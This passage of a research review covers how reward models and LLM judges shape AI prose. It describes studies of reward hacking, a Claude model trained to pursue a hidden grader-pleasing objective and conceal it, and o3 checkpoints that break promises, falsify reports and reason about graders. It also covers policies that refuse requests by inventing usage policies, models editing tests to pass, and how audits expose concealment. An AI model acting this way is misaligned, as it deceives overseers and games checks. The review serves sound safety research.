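The revising model had to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The instructions also had a maximum length, so it couldn't keep adding criteria.

A first trial used 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for fitting the instructions and five held out for checking them. On the held-out papers, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three quarters of the reversal came from lower scores for the model. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of each section, but they also became less specific to each paper.

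A rubric fitted to favour experts will favour them on the papers used for fitting. This one also favours them on held-out papers, but it might be detecting machine authorship in a way unrelated to quality. To test this, the team grouped human papers by writing quality and compared them with GPT-5.6's versions. The human advantage was 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the weakest. A rubric that detected only authorship should have favoured all three groups about equally, although weaker human papers may also have more in common with machine prose.

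A good rubric still needs a capable judge. Even with the fitted rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B still scored a model's stories and encyclopedia sections above the human originals, while the stronger judges scored the originals higher.

### What training on the new rubrics changed

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 computer science papers. After the first round, the team fitted new rubrics to the trained model's remaining weaknesses and trained it again on both sets. They then fitted a third set, which they used only for testing. GPT-5.6, which had not been the judge in training, gave the scores below. The human originals score 10 by definition.

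| Rubrics used for scoring | Before training | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Second set | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, never used in training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After round one, the model beat the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on but hadn't improved on the third set. Its score on the second set fell sharply from 10.4. The team had designed that set to expose the model's faults, so a low score was likely, but the drop means the model acquired some of those faults during training. Rubrics fitted to expert writing can still lead to reward hacking. The second round reversed the drop, and the rise on the third set suggests that some of the improvement was real.

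The story-writing experiment shows what such a fault can look like. The model continued passages from public-domain books, and one round of training raised its score on the fitted rubrics from 2.8 to 8.2, above every commercial model tested. The team also measured features of the text directly:

| | Original authors | Before training | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
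| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Before training on the rubrics, the model wrote shorter sentences than the authors did. Training doubled their length, making them much longer than the authors'. The model also went from using too few semicolons to using too many. For the results in the last column, the team multiplied the rubric reward by a second reward, which a program calculated by comparing the text's features with those of the original passage. This removed most of the excess without changing the rubric score.

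The long sentences were evidently not needed for a high rubric score. They may have spread because they appeared in continuations that earned points for matching an older author's voice. The second reward corrects the habit but doesn't show what caused it. Still, the comparison before and after training is good evidence that the habit developed under the rubric reward.

Results for Wikipedia sections were weaker. The trained model's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The team attributes this partly to the training judge, a large Qwen model that was too weak for the task.

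People made only 38 comparisons. In 18 of them, team members read sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written each one, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, team members compared story continuations and chose the trained model 19 times. They found that the untrained model often used clichéd similes, such as air that hung over a table "like a warm cloth".

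Such lopsided results would rarely occur by chance. But the readers had helped develop the method and knew what it was meant to improve, and they never compared the trained model with the original writers or a leading commercial model. Their votes support the claim that training improved this model's writing, but can't confirm its place near the top of the rubric rankings.

### Judges that reason before scoring

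Giving weak judges time to reason might make them less likely to reward bad prose. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with general chatbot requests. The researchers treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning and then reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies with each kind of judge and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses.

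Policies trained with the immediate judges showed ordinary reward hacking. Their scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from the large model began to fall. Giving these judges rubrics written by the large model didn't solve the problem. The reasoning judges seemed far better, because policies trained with them also earned high scores from the large model.

The policies had earned some of those scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The last step resembles the self-praise that other developers found in rubric training. One small model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, used this strategy to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash in a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and it ranked above several much stronger models.

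Overrating a refusal is a more obvious failure than overrating ornate prose, because a refusal has no literary merit. It also casts doubt on the common practice of using a second, stronger judge to check whether training has improved the answers. GPT-4.1 also overrated the refusal, even though the policy had never trained on its scores. Li and colleagues also relied on a second model for their rubric scores, so their small number of human comparisons is a more serious limitation.

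Judges that look equally good in a test can also have very different effects in training. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed set of answers. But during training, the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers and is rewarded for those that a judge overrates.

### "Not X, but Y" and "rather than"

Most overrated prose makes sense, but some of it is unnecessary. Peng and colleagues, who also tested graders, measured how often the Mandarin "not X, but Y" was necessary in model prose. They checked each use for errors, then asked whether the context had suggested X and whether rejecting X told the reader anything new. For example, saying that a computer's bottleneck is "not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful if the user has just upgraded the CPU without success, but unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU.

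Of 307 uses by five commercial models, only 1.3% were wrong, but 52.8% were correct but unnecessary. In a human sample of only 33 uses, 33.3% were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the uses, and the team then audited the labels.

One answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, included a sentence rejecting the idea that the title mattered because he had finally won, which nobody had suggested. An LLM judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to a reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately". Like Heilig's judges, it gave more weight to how the writing sounded than to whether it made sense.

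One English version of this habit is the frequent use of "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) found that the phrase's rate in research papers on language processing rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. The study also had models write complete papers from only the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o used the phrase no more often than the 2019 writers had, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used it in every paper, at 1.6 to 2.2 per thousand words in their first drafts.

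Two experienced researchers on the team marked the uses that annoyed them, without knowing where each came from. They marked 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses, compared with 1.6% and none of the 2019 ones. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. But the phrase is now so common that the team estimates about half of 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy either reader. The annoying uses tended to praise the chosen option and belittle the rejected one, which was sometimes a position no researcher would defend.

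Preference data partly supports the idea that reward is responsible. In two datasets rated by people, answers that contained "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning than other answers of the same length. The advantage was only 9% in the Tülu 3 data, where GPT-4o chose the winners, and a fourth dataset, rated by GPT-4, showed no advantage. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin construction also appeared more often in the winning answers of both datasets they examined.

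Zamaraeva and colleagues also used four reward models to score real sentences and edited versions of them. In 67% to 71% of cases, the original scored higher than a version that replaced the contrast with another clause of the same length, so length can't be the whole explanation. But the replacement clauses also differed in content, and all four reward models belong to the same family.

The Mandarin construction became more common in Tülu 3 during post-training, but "rather than" became less common in the English papers that Tülu 3 8B wrote from 2026 abstracts. Its rate fell from 0.44 per thousand words after fine-tuning to 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 in the final model. The model used the phrase only about two dozen times at each stage, so the fall may be noise, but there is no sign of the rise we would expect if training rewarded the phrase. If reward created the habit in commercial models,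 their preference data or training probably differed from Tülu's in an important way.

Neither team compared models trained with and without a reward for the construction. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that would change only the preference pairs containing it. So far, there is decent evidence that several graders favour these sentences, but much weaker evidence that training with those graders led models to write them.

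Prompts can reduce models' habit of correcting themselves for effect, whatever its source. In Federico Boggia's *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the classical term for this device, three Claude models used it in Italian at two to five times the human rate. Adding one line to the prompt cut its use by about 70% in speeches and arguments. These figures are rough, since Dolan's *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (2026) reports that Boggia's detector found only 52% of genuine corrections and that fewer than half of its detections were right. Boggia suspects that the habit arose because human raters rewarded punchy phrasing, but did not measure this.

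Banning a phrase may just lead a model to use a similar one more often. When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers in response to a review, it used "rather than" less but "X, not Y" more. In papers based on 2019 abstracts, "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 uses per thousand words. The model seldom swapped one phrase for the other in the same sentence, so the change was in its overall style. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that Graphite, a marketing agency, counted a wider range of such phrases in web articles and put GPT-6 Astra's rate at about 12 times the human rate.

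### Prose that is hard to read

An unnecessary contrast wastes a reader's time, but some newer mannerisms make sentences harder to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured several constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading:

- **Stacked nouns**, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator".
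- **Nouns used as verbs**, as in "calendar it".
- **Lifeless subjects with verbs for living things**, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail". Heilig's whispering photons belong here too.
- **Missing optional words**, as in "a name he'd never hear" for "a name that he'd never hear".
- **Rare word sequences and long gaps between related words**, which make a sentence harder to predict or to hold in memory.

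The study compared nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with human text. All nine used more rare word sequences and more often gave lifeless subjects to verbs that usually take a living one. Most also had longer gaps between related words and more stacked nouns. But the human texts were imperfect matches. Chat was compared with film subtitles, and people don't write to a chatbot the way characters speak on screen.

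To separate wording from content, the team had a program translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back. Rare word sequences and several of the other constructions became less common, which suggests the models could have used plainer wording. Translation makes most text more conventional, so some drop was likely, but the older Llama models' text changed much less, which makes the result more convincing. The team did not test whether people found the models' text harder to understand.

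Clark and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards correct results whether or not anyone enjoys reading the text, and that a limited context window favors tightly packed information. A judge's taste has little to do with this explanation. In the Olmo family of open models, the change after translation was larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and larger still for the reasoning model, as the explanation would predict.

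They then tested whether changing the reward would change the wording. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, and varied the penalty for length. Many of the sentences could include or omit an optional word such as "that". Without a length penalty or a constraint keeping the model near its starting point, three training runs ended anywhere from never omitting the optional word to always omitting it. With any length penalty, all three almost always omitted it. The model also began to drop "that" from constructions that were not in its training data. Of four less closely related choices, only one shifted towards the shorter form, and only without the constraint.

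The experiment is good evidence that a reward with no criterion for grammar can still change a model's grammar. But it did not produce stacked nouns or whispering photons, and its penalty encouraged compression, whereas rubric rewards often encourage longer answers. A model trained on both kinds of reward could plausibly learn to say too much while compressing each sentence, but nobody has tested the combination yet.

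The trend sometimes reverses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult constructions, and the difference was clear in eight of them. Anthropic may have rewarded clearer writing, changed its training examples or done something else, but the measurements don't show which.

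## A model trained on purpose to please a flawed reward model

A habit such as overusing lists may be a learned reflex, reinforced by reward, that persists whatever the model believes about its grader. It may also come from reward-seeking, in which a model fits its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Both can produce similar text, and even the developer of a commercial model may not know which explanation is right.

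Anthropic therefore built a model whose objective was known in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to hide this. Other researchers then had to work out what was wrong with it.

### Teaching a model what graders like

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) summarises the training, which had two stages. In the first, the model learned to predict text that included invented documents about a fictional paper from the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all the reward models used in RLHF share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of answers that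 recommend seeing a doctor, advice that many medical rubrics reward.

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal the reason. The model had been trained on text about the other five but was never rewarded for acting on them.

Many of the biases concern style. One favours Python variable names in camelCase, although Python programmers normally write snake_case. Others favour needless decimal places, populations in brackets after country names, and film recommendations at the end of an answer. A later copy of the model told a user that July has 31.0 days. It also gave the efficiency of photosynthesis as both 3.5% and odds of about 1:28, then recommended two documentaries.

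These habits are odd enough that researchers can more easily trace them to this training. Frequent use of lists could come from pretraining, human raters or an LLM judge, but hardly anything except this training would make a model write "31.0 days".

### Quirks that were never rewarded

The five unrewarded biases test whether the quirks share a cause. If they do, rewarding some quirks, such as chocolate and camelCase, should bring out the rest, including the one that affects how the model ends a poem. Rewarding some should have no effect on the others if each quirk is a separate reflex. The table shows results from Anthropic's interpretability researchers for two rewarded and two unrewarded biases.

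| What reward models supposedly prefer | Rewarded in training? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate in recipes | Yes | Named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup |
| Encouragement to vote, in political discussions | Yes | Added it after a list of law schools in 56% of samples |
| A closing verse about the poem itself | No | Added one to a one-line poem about 85% of the time |
| Advice to call 9-1-1, in discussions of law | No | Added it after the list of law schools in 42% of samples |

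Each percentage comes from a single prompt, so we can infer little from it about how often the quirk appears elsewhere. The better evidence is that closing verses became more common during the second stage, when training rewarded only other quirks.

The documents alone could explain some of this, since a model that has read many pages linking AI systems with closing verses may write such verses without trying to raise its score. A further test avoids this problem by using preferences that the model has never encountered. The researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which revealed that reward models prefer, say, bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer used bullet points. For comparison, they attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. During training, the model's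 tendency to favour reward models' preferences over people's grew by 11 percentage points. This increase is modest, but mere exposure to the idea of bullet points can't explain it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. They used DPO in place of reinforcement learning:

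1. The model wrote six answers to each prompt. For four of them, its instructions were to get the highest possible score from a reward model.
2. A classifier counted how many of the supposed biases each answer exploited.
3. The two answers with the highest counts became the preferred examples, and the two with the lowest became the rejected ones.
4. The team removed any example in which one of five held-out biases appeared or could have applied.

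After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often. When the team instead used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone, the model exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than it had after training on the documents. Two models can therefore exploit the same trained biases but differ on the held-out ones.

Those results don't prove that fine-tuning produced only reflexes. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-out quirk would have fitted but did not appear. Fine-tuning on such examples trains a model to leave the quirk out. DPO is less affected, because it is based on the difference between two answers, and usually neither had the quirk. So a failure to generalise is weaker evidence for reflexes than successful generalisation is for a shared cause.

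The Llama model also did poorly on the test with news articles. It favoured reward models' preferences only slightly more than other people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it has internalised the objective of pleasing reward models. The held-out quirks support this conclusion, but the model may have learned to act on a particular list of biases without acquiring a general aim of raising its score.

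### What the quirks have in common

The original model's internal activity gives more direct evidence of a shared cause. The interpretability researchers used a tool that breaks this activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. One feature, which responded to the fictional Oxford study, was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The model had apparently come to associate the study with the assistant role.

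Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the advice to call 9-1-1 after the list of law schools from 42% of samples to 6%, and eliminated the encouragement to vote. It also cut closing verses to about a quarter of their earlier rate. An unrewarded quirk and a rewarded one therefore depended on the same features.

The reward-model features contributed to the model's suggestion of chocolate for the soup, but other features, including some related to herbs, contributed more. Training had evidently built a direct habit of suggesting chocolate alongside the general tendency to please reward models. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the direct habit was not quite enough by itself. A single quirk can come partly from habit and partly from reward-seeking, and rewarded quirks are a poor way to tell the two apart.

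In the Llama copy, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model added populations, decimals, film recommendations or encouragement to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study. But it also responds to chemistry and technology in ordinary text, and the team did not test whether suppressing it removed the quirks.

These results suggest that seemingly unrelated quirks in any model's style may share a cause. A developer might see needless decimals and film recommendations as separate faults and penalise each one. If both come from a tendency to please the grader, the penalties would leave that tendency in place, and new quirks could appear whenever the model learned of another of the grader's preferences.

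But finding several oddities together is weak evidence that a model is trying to please its reward model. A model that imitates another model's answers can copy many of that model's mannerisms, and GRPO can reinforce several habits just because they appear in the same high-scoring answers. The spread of a quirk to new settings is not enough evidence either. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins in conversations where no reward had favoured them, but this was the same quirk that had been rewarded elsewhere. Anthropic's model is stronger evidence because it showed quirks it had only read about, in addition to the ones it was rewarded for.

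### The blind audit

Anthropic then gave the model to four teams of researchers who did not know its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and failed despite considerable effort.

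The second group had only one team, so differences in skill or luck could have contributed to the result. But the result is plausible, because the model had been trained to deny its motive and its quirks look like clumsy attempts to be helpful. An outside reader could collect dozens of these quirks without learning that the model linked them to reward models.

Two techniques got around the concealment. Sparse autoencoders, another tool for finding features, revealed internal activity related to the objective even during harmless requests. The second technique was to have the model write the user's next message. Training had taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Sheshadri and colleagues report that only 1.2% of such samples from the original model revealed information about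 the biases, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama copy.

### Later audits

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too optimistic.

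The agent relied heavily on interpretability tools and a search of the training data, which overlap more than they seem to. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one that had never processed them. The first autoencoder may have worked partly as an indirect way to search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that did not need this data. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description, with higher rewards for better reconstructions. An auditing agent could then prompt the model for a recipe, see chocolate in it, and read descriptions that identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Agents with this tool found the root cause without access to the training data, although the tool began as a copy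 of the model already trained on the documents. Its descriptions often contain false details, so the team looks for recurring themes.

The tool mainly helped agents connect the quirks to their cause. It did not help them find significantly more quirks. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got nearly the opposite result with the Llama copy. They added a small set of weights, trained on hundreds of other models, that prompts a model to describe its own learned behaviour. The Llama copy reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the added weights and two without them. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had never been trained to show. It never reported trying to raise its score. Such self-descriptions need checking, because the added weights can also make a model report behaviours it doesn't have.

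Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a second, "honest" persona that takes over after the Llama copy has answered and reviews the answer. The persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model judging from the text alone caught 46.1% of the exploiting answers. The ordinary model had no comparable training in reviewing answers, which may account for some of the gap. That difference can't easily explain why the persona's reviews often named the fictional biases and sometimes the Oxford study, since neither appeared in its training examples.

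Asking the model is much less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked both the Llama copy and the ordinary Llama model 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviour. Both gave answers too unreliable for a real audit.

In one of Fraser-Taliente's comparisons, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. The agents with more data assumed that the fault came from later training, so they mostly looked there. They could find examples of the quirks, but the documents that explained them were in the pretraining data. Anyone tracing a habit of style could make the same mistake.

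### How far the case carries over

Anthropic installed the objective deliberately. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the project took months and required new techniques. The case shows that a model can have such an objective and what its writing may look like, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The months of work are not evidence that such objectives are rare, since the team needed a model whose objective it could verify.

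The model's training documents also described what reward models prefer, whereas a policy in rubric training normally has to discover this from its scores. This difference may be shrinking, because researchers now publish many papers on the real biases of LLM judges, and later models may well train on them.

Teaching a model about invented biases may be easier than changing what it has already learned. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to keep them from becoming broadly misaligned when they later learned to reward hack. The models described reward hacking more favourably but still became misaligned. Documents steered later behaviour predictably when they introduced a new association, but much less so when they contradicted an old one. The link between chocolate and reward models' preferences was new,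 so Anthropic's model may have been a favourable case for this kind of training.

The success of the audits also may not carry over to a model that worked out what its grader favours from rewards alone. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. A model trained only on rewards would have no document like the Oxford study for an auditor to find. The held-out test would also be harder to run, because researchers would first need to know which habits the model believed its grader favoured but had not been rewarded for in training.

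## Do models write for the grader? Tests on OpenAI's o3 and the dispute over reflexes

Anthropic trained its hidden-objective model to please reward models, so that experiment could not show whether ordinary training has the same effect. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a way to measure this. They applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several points in its reinforcement learning. As training went on, o3 increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when it believed users or OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite.

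The team tested coding style and honesty, so the result does not show whether prose habits work the same way. The closest evidence on prose comes from Anthropic, which found that suppressing a model's awareness of a grader made some of its mannerisms less common.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model puts a bulleted list in almost every answer. The lists may be a learned reflex or a form of reward-seeking, or the model may believe that readers like lists and want to please them. These explanations make different predictions only when the model thinks that graders and readers disagree:

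| What the model believes | Lists are a reflex | The model seeks reward | The model wants to please readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders dislike lists, readers like them | Keeps using lists | Uses fewer | Keeps using lists |
| Readers dislike lists, graders like them | Keeps using lists | Keeps using lists | Uses fewer |

Chatbots often keep using a mannerism after users tell them to stop. This counts against the idea that the model is trying to please the user, but it doesn't show whether the mannerism is a reflex or reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would also keep using the mannerism if it thought its grader still liked it. A better test changes what the model believes about the grader.

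*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as a tendency whose strength depends on the type of task. A model might reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training, but rarely do so in ordinary conversation.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The simplest way to tell a model what its grader likes is to put it in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. When a prompt described a grader and users with opposing coding preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code that users supposedly wanted. In another case, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its code would have made it look as if it was trying to serve users rather than the grader.

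Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model with invented blog posts, company memos, academic papers and other documents, much as Anthropic had done with its fictional Oxford study. The documents described what graders rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, because the model being trained might then have copied the behaviour without pursuing the reward.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences, and the results were misleading. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leaders must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model could likewise infer that users want whatever graders reward. To rule this out, the team wrote documents in which the two parties wanted opposite things.

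A routine choice in the Python programming language shows how the measurement works. A programmer can build a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a for-loop. The test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer for-loops.
2. Fine-tune another copy on documents in which graders reward for-loops and users prefer comprehensions.
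3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
4. Calculate the difference:

grader gap = rate when graders reward comprehensions − rate when graders reward for-loops

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences instead might have rates of 30% and 70%, which gives a gap of −40 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit of using comprehensions might use them 90% of the time regardless of the claims in the documents, and its gap would be zero.

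A gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model is indifferent to graders or that fine-tuning on the documents failed. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results. They also found that a model could answer direct questions about the documents but fail to recall them during a task.

For most comparisons, the team converted each rate *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), before subtracting. Percentage points can understate a change near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. The gap between 30% and 70% is 40 points and the gap between 90% and 98% is only 8, but both gaps are about 1.7 in log-odds.

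### The gap widened as o3 trained

The team tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The tests covered three choices of coding style: whether to use comprehensions or for-loops, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should recover from errors or stop at once. None of these choices has a correct answer, so the model had little reason to favour one option except that someone wanted it.

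The documents set graders, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. The law served as a control, since it should have little effect on how a model writes code. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices, six pairs and two opposite sets of documents. It then ran each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with the user, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. In the three pairs without a grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues take this as evidence that training made o3 more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

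The comparison is useful but not decisive. If o3 already leaned slightly towards graders and had no preference between users and OpenAI's leaders, later checkpoints that had only learned the documents better would show wider grader gaps, while the other gaps would stay near zero. The team separately examined whether better learning from the documents or longer reasoning could explain the rise, and concluded that neither could.

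The rise was large and nearly steady on short Python problems but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises, where some of the grader gaps may have shrunk slightly. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but the model may have recalled the documents less often on those exercises. The results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints had not been through the safety training OpenAI gives a model before release.

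In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasons that OpenAI's code graders reward single quotation marks, then uses them throughout its program. The documents also stated that OpenAI's leaders wanted double quotation marks, but the model recalled only the grader's preference. A model can therefore follow the grader's preference because it thinks of the grader first, without ever choosing between the two. The team picked its transcripts as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happened.

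### Honesty that depended on the grader

Another experiment tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than quotation marks. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model needs that tool to finish its task. The team wrote one new set of documents in which graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty, and another set with the preferences reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

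| Checkpoint | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents. Training on documents about graders who rewarded finishing the task therefore changed that rate little, while training on documents about graders who rewarded honesty brought it close to zero. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after training on either set, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

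The documents described situations much like the test, which may have made them easy to apply. But both checkpoints learned from the same documents, so this similarity alone does not explain why the late one responded so much more strongly. In a second test, the model faced penalties unless it falsified a report to regulators. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

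In a published transcript from the first test, the late checkpoint's reasoning did include both preferences. It stated that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure, and then that graders usually check whether the tests pass. The model followed the graders' preference, making the promise and using the tool anyway.

Højmark and colleagues worry that training a reward-seeking model to behave better may only teach it what its graders reward in particular settings. The same could happen with a penalty for self-praise, though they did not test this on prose. The model might stop praising itself in answers it expects a judge to check but continue elsewhere. A developer who measured the habit only under test conditions would think the penalty had worked.

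### Checking the method on models with known aims

The team also tried the measurement on models with a known aim, since nobody knows in advance whom o3 tries to please. It trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python problems, each version most favored the party it had been trained to please. On comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please graders favored them over users by 81 points.

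On the other three task sets, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured graders and this version had learned its role least reliably. Their explanation is plausible, particularly as training did move this version closer to users, but a method that exaggerated the grader's influence would give the same result. Changes between checkpoints are more trustworthy than the size of any one gap, because every checkpoint learns from the same documents.

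Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks, with a reward whenever their code passed a set of tests. Both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on the choice between comprehensions and for-loops, averaging the grader gap over all three rivals:

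| Model | Original | After learning to edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. If the models had learned only to edit tests, the way they wrote lists should not have changed. The much larger change in gpt-oss-120b also matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to seek reward more quickly and reasoned about it more openly. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that learning to exploit one grader can make a model more attentive to graders in general.

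Reward hacking does not always involve reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about the reward. A model that ends every answer by praising itself could have learned to do so the same way.

### Reasoning about graders

Researchers can also look for mentions of graders in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In March 2026, OpenAI described an increase in what it calls metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to make decisions in it.

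While deciding whether to falsify a record, an o3 checkpoint speculated that a language model might rate how believable its answer was, or that the training environment might check for certain keywords. A model that reasoned this way about a writing task could include whatever words it expected a rubric to reward. But the example comes from an honesty test, and OpenAI did not look for effects on prose.

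Metagaming became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, in tests of both its capabilities and its alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

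Later alignment training did not reliably remove it. The table compares the last checkpoint from this stage with the released version of o3.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying a record | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the last of these tests, the rate of misconduct also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may still have been thinking about graders without writing it down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which was true.

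Written metagaming is very rare in everyday use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of the company's own recent Codex conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. Most of the mannerisms that annoy readers are far more common, so written reasoning about graders can't account for them, though reasoning that a model doesn't write down could.

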